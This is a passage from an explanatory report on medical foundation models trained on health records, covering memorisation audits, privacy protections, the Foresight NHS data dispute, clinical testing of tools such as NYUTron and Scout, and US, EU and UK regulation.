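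The results are mostly reassuring for EHRMamba2, but some of the tests were weak. The probing classifier performed no better than chance, although generated timelines predicted the same kinds of diagnosis with AUROCs of up to 0.75. The classifier seems to have missed even ordinary medical information, so its failure to find private details offers little reassurance. In the subgroup test, the two worrying codes were dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, each of which is itself evidence of the substance abuse or mental illness that the test was looking for.

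### Training patients and strangers

The published results for sensitive diagnoses also lack a comparison with patients the model had never seen. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, using the ETHOS encoding. A model that does equally well for training patients and unseen patients is probably using general patterns, but one that does better for training patients has memorised something.

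The researchers first had the model continue the records of 3,000 patients from each group. When given long histories, it recovered slightly more of the next 100 tokens for training patients, by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

They then chose 300 patients with depression from each group. For each patient, they gave the model the shortest opening stretch of the record that no other training patient shared, and generated 20 continuations. They repeated this with patients who had no depression code. For a third test, they trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. The label, a type of planted marker called a canary, has no medical meaning, so the model can recover it only by memorising it.

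| Test, at the version with the lowest validation loss | Training patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations with depression, patients who had it | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Continuations with depression, patients who did not | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| AUROC for the random label | 0.549 | 0.500 |

The model generated depression more often for patients who had it, but this was equally true of patients outside the training data, so the depression test found no leak. The test with random labels found some memorisation. To check that the method could detect severe memorisation, the researchers trained a model on only 1,000 patients until it had memorised them. Its AUROC for the labels was 1.000 for those patients and 0.500 for everyone else.

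The depression result is limited because the opening stretches were short and some patients' diagnoses came so late in the record that the continuation may have ended before reaching them. The canary result shows only that the model had retained an arbitrary fact about some patients in its training data, not that anyone could extract a diagnosis.

#### When the average hides a few exposed patients

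An average can look safe even when a small group of patients is fully exposed. If the model had perfectly memorised the labels of 1,000 of the 228,508 patients and nothing about the others, the AUROC would rise only from 0.500 to about 0.504.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem by running membership inference attacks on medical AI models and measuring the risk to each patient. Earlier studies had found such attacks no better than chance, but they measured only the average risk, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Knolle and colleagues found that the attacks worked well on some patients, and that larger models had substantially more such patients. Underrepresented groups, defined by disease, race, insurance, sex or type of scan, were at disproportionate risk. The study leaves open whether the same patients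 are also more exposed to other attacks, such as attribute inference.

### Epic's privacy claim

Curiosity's largest model went through its training records roughly 12 times. Repetition can increase memorisation, but this doesn't show that Curiosity leaks anything.

In March 2026, Epic publicised comments by Rahul Shah, one of Curiosity's developers, that the model contains no identifiable personal information and that researchers can query it without being able to extract patient data. The model probably contains no names, because its vocabulary has no tokens for them. Even without names, testing is needed to find out whether anyone can extract patient data, and Epic's announcement includes no test results.

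Curiosity probably memorised little on average. It has about nine parameters per training patient, while Stibbe and colleagues' model has about 217. Their model memorised only weakly, even though its training settings imply that it went through its records several hundred times. A model with 1 billion parameters is almost certainly too small to store all 136 billion tokens of its training records. But it could still have memorised a few thousand unusual patients, which would barely change the average.

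Epic could test the claim in four ways:

1. Compare predictions for training patients with those for the 11.8 million test patients. Epic split the patients at random, so any clear difference between the groups would point to memorisation.
2. Report the most exposed patients as well as the average, with separate results for rare diseases and small groups.
3. Retrain the smallest model with random labels in the records, which would take far less computing than retraining the largest one.
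4. Let outside researchers repeat the tests on each new version, with the same access as ordinary users.

The first test needs patients whose records were not used to train the model. If Epic trained a newer version on everyone in Cosmos, the test would have to use patients who joined later, and they may differ from the training patients in other ways. Even perfect results would apply only to the attacks that somebody tried.

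### Protections and their costs

Developers can combine several protections, each with its own drawbacks:

| Protection | How it helps | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Fewer people can attack the model | Fewer outsiders can check it |
| Limits on queries | Attackers cannot collect as many outputs | Simulation needs many outputs for every patient |
| Deduplication | The model meets each patient's record fewer times | A merged record is longer and more distinctive |
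| Differential privacy | One patient can change the model only slightly | Accuracy usually falls, especially for rare diseases |
| Federated training | Records stay at each hospital | The finished model can still memorise them |
| Synthetic records | Researchers can work with invented patients | The generator may copy real patients |

Epic already restricts access to Cosmos and removes duplicate records from it, according to Waxler and colleagues. Query limits are harder to set for a model like Curiosity because normal use can require many simulations. A hospital that estimates readmission risk for 1,000 patients a day, with 60 simulated timelines for each, runs 60,000 simulations a day.

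Differential privacy is the only protection in the table with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much each patient can change the model's parameters, then adds random noise to the changes. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one patient, and any set S of possible models, the basic guarantee is:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

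A smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose an attacker starts with a 50% belief that a woman's record was in the training data. With ε = 1, seeing the model can raise that belief to at most 73%. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, which guarantees almost no privacy. A hospital should therefore ask for the value of ε and check that the guarantee covers a patient's whole record, not just a single visit.

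Georg Kaissis, who worked with Knolle, says in a Technical University of Munich announcement (TUM, 2026) that differential privacy makes membership inference much harder without affecting the model's calculations. The claim that it doesn't affect the calculations is too optimistic as a general rule, because noise that hides one patient also hides part of what the model could learn from ten patients with the same rare disease. Predictions for these patients, who may need the protection most, are likely to lose the most accuracy.

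In federated training, which Burkhart and colleagues studied for event models, each hospital trains on its own records and shares only changes to the model. This avoids a central database that someone could steal. The shared model can still memorise patients, so federated training works best with differential privacy.

Synthetic records, which a model generates, need the same checks as the model. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) compared the membership tests reported for four generators and found that each measured something different. CEHR-GPT's test ignored the order of events, for example, while RawMed's compared records position by position. A hospital can't tell from these scores which generator is safer. Synthetic data may also be of little use for studying rare conditions. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that EHRMamba2 generated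 rare codes less often than they occur in real records.

### The Foresight dispute in England

Even with strong privacy protections, developers may not have had permission to use the records. Permission was the main question about the model Foresight, which researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on national NHS data. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes de-identified data on about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023. Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the researchers used Meta's language model Llama 2.

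The case for using national data is that it includes minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom smaller datasets often miss. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* also suggested that Foresight could predict hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses early enough for the NHS to act. NHS England kept the data and the trained model inside its Secure Data Environment, where only approved researchers could use them. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing but could not see the data or the model.

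#### Why doctors objected

*Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each general practice (GP) in England is the legal controller of its patients' records. The practice decides who receives the data and is accountable for that decision. During the pandemic, NHS England collected GP data for COVID-19 research. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that in June 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it that this data was being used to train an AI model.

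The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond what was permitted (RCGP, 2025). NHS England told Pulse that it would pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

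Both sides must have known that the permission had limits, because a year earlier the Joint GP IT Committee (2024) had written to NHS England about a pilot that would create a legal basis for using GP data beyond COVID-19.

NHS England's case study presents Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, and lists uses beyond COVID-19 research as a future aim. This defence is partly reasonable, because the pandemic delayed treatment for many other illnesses and research on its effects may need data on heart attacks and cancer. But people can also use a general model to answer questions unrelated to COVID-19, and this range of uses is its main attraction. Permission for one purpose is therefore hard to apply to such a model unless the data controller also restricts what people can ask it.

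#### Opt-outs

Nobody asked the 57 million people individually whether their records could be used. Patients in England can tell their GP practice not to share their identifiable records for purposes other than their own care. They can also register a national opt-out from the use of confidential patient information for research and planning. The national opt-out generally doesn't cover data that an organisation has already de-identified, so it may not have kept a patient's hospital records out of Foresight.

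The campaign group medConfidential, which opposes the project, argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that researchers should respect these choices instead of working around them. It also says that de-identified records remain personal data, and the possibility of re-identification supports this. It adds that a trained model should never leave the secure environment because it may contain patient data. Memorisation tests could give some evidence about how much patient data the model holds.

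If a patient opts out after training, NHS England can delete her record from the database, but the model has already learned from it. The surest way to remove the record's influence is to retrain the model without it.

#### Where the matter stands

medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO in July 2025. It argued that a single line in a 2020 register of data uses could not justify a project that began in 2023. In September 2025, the ICO answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, but withheld part of the information, according to the disclosure entry ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

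The only detailed account of the outcome comes from medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. It says the ICO decided that NHS England was the data controller, and that Health Data Research UK, the institute that arranged the researchers' access, was not. It also says the ICO accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. medConfidential is a party to the dispute, and it believes the ICO's report is not public, which would make its account hard for outsiders to check.

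In August 2026, the researchers published a preprint about the model. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they say that before the pause they had trained several versions and scored their predictions, but had not yet asked to export the results. Nobody outside the secure environment could therefore have checked the benefits that supporters described in 2025.

The rules for GP data have also changed. In November 2025, Digital Health reported, in an article relayed by MediFormatica, that the government planned to open pandemic data to other research through an order called "GP Data for Consented Research". medConfidential says a new order took effect in 2026. If it is the same one, its title suggests that it covers studies whose participants agreed to take part, so it may not help Foresight. medConfidential also says Foresight has never gone to NHS England's independent advisory group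 on data, and after the August preprint it described the project as still paused.

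## Trying a model with clinicians before relying on it

Old records can show whether a model's predictions were accurate, but not what doctors and nurses would have done with them. A correct readmission estimate does not help a patient if it arrives after she has gone home, or if no nurse has time to call her. A hospital therefore has to test the model together with the people who will use it. Testing in stages makes sense because the early stages cost little and put few patients at risk.

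### Four stages of testing

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The software makes predictions on live data, but staff don't see them | Whether the data arrive in time, how accurate the predictions are on today's patients, and how many alarms there would be | Accuracy and calibration meet targets set in advance, including for important patient groups, and staff could handle the alarms |
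| Test cases | Clinicians make decisions about past patients, with and without the model | Whether the model improves decisions, and whether clinicians notice when it is wrong | Decisions improve overall, and clinicians reject most of the wrong predictions |
| Limited pilot | A few wards use the model for real patients | Whether it fits into the working day, and how often staff act on it | Staff respond as planned, and reviewers find no serious harm from the model |
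| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or wards get the predictions | Whether patients do better | Patients benefit enough to justify the cost and any harm |

The hospital should set numerical thresholds for these conditions before it sees any results. For a readmission model, it might require that at least 15 of the 50 patients on each week's call list would have been readmitted without a call. Each use also needs its own tests, because doctors who make good decisions about readmission with a model may not make good decisions about sepsis with it.

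### NYUTron's silent run

NYUTron, the language model trained on NYU Langone Health's own notes, is an early example of the first stage. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) connected it to the hospitals' record system from January to April 2022, as they report in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. Whenever a doctor signed a discharge note, the model estimated the patient's risk of readmission within 30 days. The predictions did not guide anyone's care.

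The model's AUROC was 0.841 on randomly chosen old notes, 0.802 on notes from after the training period, and 0.787 in the live test, so its performance fell only modestly.

The number of alarms was a bigger problem. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a readmission, and NYUTron flagged 2,692 of these, or 82%. But only 21% of its alarms were right, which means it flagged about 13,100 discharges, or 45% of the total, at a rate of more than 100 a day. A higher threshold would give the nurses a shorter list but would also miss more readmissions.

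Six doctors then reviewed 100 of the readmissions that the model had correctly predicted. They judged 61 to be unplanned and 27 to be preventable. If those 100 were typical, only about one alarm in 18 was for a readmission that better care could have prevented.

The model also gave planned readmissions a higher average predicted risk (82%) than unplanned ones (32%), so a nurse who started at the top of the list would mostly have called people whose return the doctors had already arranged. Counting only unplanned readmissions as the outcome would have avoided this. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the approach still needed randomised trials of what staff do in response to each prediction.

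A prospective test can also compare the model with staff judgment. AONL's *Study: AI could help EDs to predict admissions* describes a study at six Mount Sinai emergency departments, where researchers compared more than two months of predictions from a task-specific admission model with nurses' assessments at triage. About 500 nurses took part. If nurses forecast admissions as well as a model does, the hospital may not need the model.

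### Curiosity after emergency visits for abdominal pain

Most people who go to an American emergency department with abdominal pain go home the same day, but some come back sicker. *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* (2026), a preprint from Yale, tests whether Curiosity can predict who will return, when, and whether the hospital will then admit them.

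The study was retrospective, not prospective. In 2026, the researchers analysed emergency visits from 2022. They drew a random sample of 3,000 adults from 150,030 eligible patients in Cosmos, leaving out anyone whose records were in the training set. The comparison was a separate XGBoost model for each outcome. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Measure | Curiosity | XGBoost |
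|---|---|---|
| AUROC for a return visit ending in admission, within 30 days | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) | 0.70 (0.65–0.75) |
| PR-AUC for the same outcome | 0.37 (0.29–0.46) | 0.13 (0.09–0.19) |
| Patients whose most likely path was correct, out of 36 possible paths | 45.9% | 41.0% |

The first two results are strong. Only 4.1% of the patients returned and were then admitted, so a PR-AUC of 0.37 is about nine times what random guessing would give. Curiosity's lead in predicting the whole path was much smaller, and its score of 45.9% is impressive only if guessing the most common path for every patient would score clearly lower.

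The preprint describes the predictions as calibrated. Across 45 steps between events, such as from one kind of visit to the next, the median error between simulated and observed frequencies was 1.3 percentage points. An error of that size is small for a common step but would be almost a third of a 4.1% risk. Agreement across the whole group also doesn't show that 30% of the patients given a 30% risk of returning actually return.

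The model was tested on new patients, but its training data probably included other patients from the same hospitals and period. The published Curiosity models were trained on records up to April 2025, including other patients' care in 2022. A silent run at a hospital today would be a harder test.

Doctors had already judged all 3,000 patients well enough to go home. The results could help a hospital choose whom to call the next day. They can't support the use Epic suggested earlier, deciding whether to admit a patient with abdominal pain, because the study included no patients whom doctors kept in the hospital.

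The test is also not fully independent. Fierce Healthcare attributes the preprint to researchers at Yale School of Medicine and says it has not been peer reviewed. Epic says Yale researchers helped write the original Curiosity paper (Waxler and colleagues), which lists one author as affiliated with both Yale and the governing council of Cosmos. The data also came from Epic's database. The numbers may still be right, but a hospital that had no part in developing Curiosity should repeat the test.

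Some hospitals may already be trying a model with clinicians before relying on it. In February 2026, Epic opened Curiosity to researchers who use Cosmos, along with tools for viewing simulated timelines. In August, 20 healthcare organisations were working to validate it, according to Fierce Healthcare, and Epic still planned to build it into its record software in March 2027. Hospitals should ask to see the 20 organisations' results before then, including any failures.

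### Triage with and without ARES

The second stage is under way for ARES, the warning system that simulates hospital patients' futures. Roberts, Pelkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage*, published the design of a study in which at least 30 clinicians judge 20 real cases from the Boston hospital. The cases come from patients whose records ARES did not train on. The study works as follows:

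1. Each clinician receives the history, test results and scan reports of ten patients. The clinician scores how ill each patient is, ranks the ten by severity, and then ranks them again by who needs a doctor first.
2. The clinician repeats these tasks for the other ten patients, this time with a score from either ARES or a simple frailty index, which is the share of routine laboratory results outside the normal range.
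3. The clinician sees the other tool's scores for comparison and discusses both in an interview.

About half of the clinicians start with the first ten patients and half with the other ten, so every case gets rankings both with and without a tool. The researchers want to measure anchoring, the tendency to shift one's judgment towards a number just seen. They calculated that 30 clinicians would be enough to detect a shift of about two places in the ranking. By the time they submitted the protocol, 32 had joined, and they planned to analyse the data in March or April 2026. The protocol, published in July, contains no results.

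The frailty index is a good comparison for ARES because it is a sum that anyone can check by hand. If clinicians find it just as useful, a hospital could use it instead.

The design also has weaknesses. Every clinician works without a tool first, so practice or tiredness could look like an effect of the tool. The standard for a right answer is what the clinicians agree on, not what happened to the patients. If ARES correctly ranks a patient as sicker than the doctors believed, the study will count this as a disagreement. So the study can show whether ARES changes doctors' minds, but is less able to show whether it improves their judgments.

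### Scout and the time it saves

Duke Health in North Carolina has developed Scout, a language-model tool that searches a patient's record, answers questions about it and links each statement to its source. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) tested it with 20 doctors, nurses and other staff from seven specialties. The paper is still a preprint, and Duke researchers both built and tested the tool.

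Senior doctors wrote realistic tasks, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion by a team of specialists, and chose ten patients for each. Each participant completed five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record alone, starting with one or the other at random. The doctor who wrote the task then marked the answers without knowing which ones involved Scout.

| Measure | Record alone | With Scout |
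|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 9.7 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Reported workload (0–100, lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Participants' rating of their own performance (0–100, lower is better) | 20.1 | 24.9 |

Scout cut the time by 37.6% (95% confidence interval about 31% to 44%). On a scale from 0 to 10, the completeness of the answers rose by 0.84 points, while their accuracy and relevance barely changed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to half a point, and the confidence intervals ruled out a larger one.

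Participants nevertheless thought they had done slightly worse with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more sure of facts they have found themselves. The trial excluded staff who already knew the patients, so the time saved may be smaller for a doctor who has treated a patient for years.

Scout's supporters have since overstated the trial's results. Duke's chief digital officer, Jeffrey Ferranti, told Becker's Hospital Review that workload fell by 40% to 50%. The questionnaire scores for mental demand and effort fell by that much, but the overall score fell by about 27%. He also said the trial showed that Scout's summaries were as good as or better than those of senior clinicians. But each of the 20 participants worked on some cases with Scout and on others without it, and only seven of them were senior physicians.

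Duke also ran a pilot from late September to December 2025. In that time, 213 people sent Scout 6,641 requests, and about 70 were using it each week by the end. This shows that many staff found a use for the tool, but the pilot gave little evidence about safety because users rated only 4% of the replies. Duke opened Scout to all its trained physicians and advanced practice providers in July 2026.

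#### Time saved and benefit to patients

A doctor who saves 3.6 minutes on a case might use the time to talk to the patient, see more patients, or go home on time. The Scout trial did not measure how doctors used the time or whether patients were better off. Going home on time benefits the doctor, and a hospital can reasonably adopt a tool for that reason if the quality of care does not fall, but it should not present the time saved as a benefit to patients.

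Even the time saved needs measuring, because people estimate it badly. In the Stanford test of MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts discharge summaries, about two-thirds of the doctors felt they had saved time. TechTarget reports that nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary. According to the medical news service epocrates, the measured saving was at most 2.9 minutes for five of the seven doctors, and it was not statistically significant. Exhaustion scores improved from 1.75 to 1.20, but only ten doctors answered the survey, and three reported a higher mental load.

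A larger trial at the University of California, Los Angeles will give better evidence on workload. *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a plan to randomly assign 284 outpatient physicians to use Epic's summary tool or work as usual for 90 days. The main outcome is the physicians' mental load, so this trial won't show whether patients benefit either.

### Over-reliance, alert fatigue and loss of skill

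A model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised study of 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, then tried to name a likely cause and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the others used any source they chose.

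| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than those without one. Some left out important details when they described the problem, and others failed to pick out the right suggestion from the reply. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and doctors would probably give a fuller description. But a newer model with a higher exam score might not fix these problems, so developers need to test it with the people who will use it.

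Doctors can also trust a model too much. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI. The study was small and used written cases, but any hospital could copy the method by adding a few wrong predictions to its test cases and counting how often its own doctors catch them. The researchers in the Scout trial told participants to verify their work, but busy staff may check less carefully when nobody has asked them to.

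Too many false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore the alarms. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports a test of one of Epic's task-specific models on 166,943 children's emergency visits in New York. Only 3% of its alarms were right, or about 32 false alarms for every true one. The study did not measure how staff responded, but that many false alarms might lead nurses to ignore them.

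The same model could also make staff too confident when it raises no alarm. It found only 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and only 22% of those in Black children. The article reports that a child without an alarm had a 99% chance of not having sepsis, but sepsis was so rare in this group that the chance was already 99.9% before the model made any prediction.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Marking a growth on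 a screen is also quite different from estimating the chance of readmission. Still, a hospital could watch for the same effect by occasionally asking doctors to record their own estimate before they see the model's.

### Randomised trials with patient outcomes

Trials that measure patient outcomes are rare partly because they need so many patients. Suppose 16% of patients normally return within 30 days, and the hospital hopes that calls guided by a model will lower this to 14%. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, at the usual level of significance, the number of patients in each group is about:

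n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 5,000 patients in each group. The trial would need about 73,000 in each to detect a fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.8%. It may also have to randomise whole wards, since a nurse who sees predictions for some patients could start to treat the others differently. That further raises the number of patients needed, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

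A model with modest accuracy may still help if staff respond well to its alerts. Epic's Deterioration Index, whose AUROC averaged 0.79 in outside tests, is a task-specific score for ward patients who may be getting worse. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports on a study at a New Jersey health system where alerts from the score went automatically to emergency teams within the hospital. Mortality was 18% lower than among comparison patients, but how much of that difference can be attributed to the alerts depends on how similar the two groups were. The study also tested the score and the teams together, so a hospital that installed only the score should not expect the same result.

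No randomised trial appears to have shown that an event model improves patient outcomes. The published tests of Curiosity, ARES, Delphi-2M, SurvivEHR and TWICE all used past records. The models may still be useful, but nobody can yet say whether patients are better off when doctors use one.

A large health system could run a trial on readmissions. NYU Langone had nearly 30,000 discharges in four months, about three times the 10,000 that the calculation above requires. Nurses could call the 50 patients at highest risk according to Curiosity in one group of wards, and the 50 at highest risk according to the hospital's existing score in the other. Because both groups would get the same number of calls, any difference in readmissions would show whether Curiosity's list was better.

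## Approving and monitoring a model with many uses

A successful trial of Curiosity's readmission estimates would support one use of one version of the model. Doctors could still use the same model to predict strokes, and Epic could replace it a month later. Medical device law is poorly suited to such a product because regulators judge a device by its intended use, meaning what the manufacturer wants people to use it for, and people can use a foundation model for predictions that its developer never listed.

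### Approving each use or the model itself

In American law, a company's labels, advertising and product design all count as evidence of a product's intended use. The company's knowledge that doctors use the product in some other way is not enough by itself to make that an intended use. These rules work for a heart valve, which has one obvious purpose. But a company could label a general model "for hospital planning" and leave doctors free to ask it anything. Such a label would be hard to defend for Curiosity, because Epic has suggested that the model could help decide whether to admit a patient with abdominal pain.

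One response is to approve each use separately, so that a readmission estimate for adults at discharge is one product and a stroke estimate is another. The regulator can then ask for evidence that fits the decision, including the alarm threshold and the harm from a missed case. Curiosity's results support this approach, since the model predicted worsening kidney disease well and strokes less well. The drawback is that a developer with 40 uses would have to submit 40 applications that mostly repeat the same description of the training data, and it might never seek approval for uses in rare diseases.

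The other response is to assess the underlying model once. A regulator would examine the training data, the memorisation tests, the calibration on a broad sample of tasks and the procedure for updates. This could catch a shared fault, such as a missing token for death, before it affects every product built on the model. However, passing 78 tasks is weak evidence that the model will pass another one.

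The two approaches work best together. The developer could submit one file on the model and a short file on each clinical use, with accuracy and calibration results for that use. Approving the model should never count as approving a use.

There is little precedent for either approach. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor, but it performs only that one task. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan found no equivalent authorisation of a foundation model in diabetes care, and they describe the regulatory path for such models as contested.

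### The FDA's four criteria

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device law. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which isn't legally binding. The current version dates from 29 January and replaced one that was only three weeks old. Software has to meet all four criteria to escape regulation as a device. The right-hand column applies them to Curiosity's readmission estimate, if a doctor uses it to decide on discharge:

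| Criterion | Does the estimate meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment | Probably, because the input is codes and finished test results |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Probably |
| It supports recommendations to a health professional | Yes for a doctor or nurse, no for a patient |
| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on it | Doubtful |

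Whether a foundation model meets the first criterion depends on the data it analyses. The FDA counts heart traces, continuous glucose readings and genetic sequences as patterns, but generally not vital signs taken at separate visits. If a company sold them for diagnosis, SleepFM would fail the criterion because it analyses overnight signals, and RETFound would fail because it analyses images. An intensive-care model that takes in a continuous heart rate would probably fail too.

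The FDA has relaxed its reading of the third criterion. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the new guidance no longer strictly rules out risk scores. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules when software gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this policy as a decision not to enforce the law rather than a new interpretation of it, and notes that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". A vendor that depends on the policy could lose its protection if the FDA changes it.

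The fourth criterion is the main obstacle for Curiosity. A doctor can see that 12 of 60 timelines contained a readmission, but not which parts of the patient's history produced that number. Epic could show the model's results for similar past patients and how the estimate changes when each major diagnosis is removed from the input. The FDA would have to judge whether that is enough. Even if the software met all four criteria, the US health secretary could bring it back under device law by finding that it was reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

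Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that the FDA's commissioner presented the January changes as a way to promote AI, although the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. The FDA made the changes without asking for public comment. The next day it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). But the decision-support guidance still lists an international document with the same name as the withdrawn guidance among the policies the FDA intends to follow, so developers may be unsure what evidence the agency expects.

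#### Updates and generative models

Device manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve changes in advance. They submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes each planned change, the tests the new version must pass and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

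A plan suits a readmission model that its developer retrains every year. Such a plan is harder to write for a foundation model, because one round of retraining changes the model's answers to every question. The plan would need a test for each authorised use, and it couldn't add a new intended use.

The FDA has also sought outside advice on generative AI from its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which can't make rules. At its first meeting, in November 2024, the committee discussed what evidence generative AI devices need before release and how to monitor them afterwards. A year later it discussed generative AI devices for mental health.

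### The end of federal model cards

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that holds patient records. Hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. A rule called HTI-1 used this system to make vendors disclose how their prediction tools worked. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), certified software had until the end of 2024 to show, in plain language, a tool's developer, funding, intended use, out-of-scope use, and training and test data. People often call such a disclosure a model card. The out-of-scope entry was especially relevant to general models, because the vendor had to state what the tool was not for.

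ONC is now removing these requirements. In October 2026 it published a rule, HTI-5, which takes effect on 28 December. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the rule ends the required disclosures and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Ward doctors may not read model cards, but hospital committees also need them when deciding whether to buy a tool.

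The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that other hospital and clinician groups objected that the proposed change would require them to vet AI tools themselves. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

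Until then, hospitals will depend on their contracts for this information, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises. ONC expects developers to invest their savings in new technology rather than lower their prices, so hospitals may take on the extra checking without paying less for the software. The FDA's fourth criterion will still give vendors that want to stay outside device law some reason to explain their tools to doctors.

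### European, British and international rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose, including claims in promotional material. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, and is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in all these classes before they are sold.

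Such software also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act because it needs that assessment. Its provider must manage risks, check data quality, keep logs, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after release. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The European Commission has proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act under which most of these duties would not apply directly.

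The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which are the closest the EU comes to assessing an underlying model. These rules probably don't cover Curiosity. The Commission's guidelines set a threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training and cover models that generate language or turn text into images or video. Curiosity generates medical events, and its training compute appears to be below the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the largest published Curiosity model, this gives 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹², or about 10²² operations, a tenth of the threshold.

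The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also uses intended purpose to decide what counts as a medical device. In 2023 it stated that a language model is likely to be a medical device if its developer designs, adapts or markets it for medical purposes. The agency has since worked with manufacturers to test ways of regulating AI devices, through a programme called AI Airlock. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules.

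The World Health Organization published guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. Its more than 40 recommendations are not binding. The guidance divides responsibility among the developer of a model, the provider that builds a service on it and the organisation that deploys the service. It recommends that governments assign a regulator to approve models for health care, and that independent auditors examine widely used models after release.

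### One readmission forecast with two uses

Suppose a hospital discharges 160 patients in a month, each with a predicted readmission risk of 20%. The bed manager needs only the expected total, about 32 readmissions. A ward doctor might use the same forecast to decide whether one of those patients should go home today.

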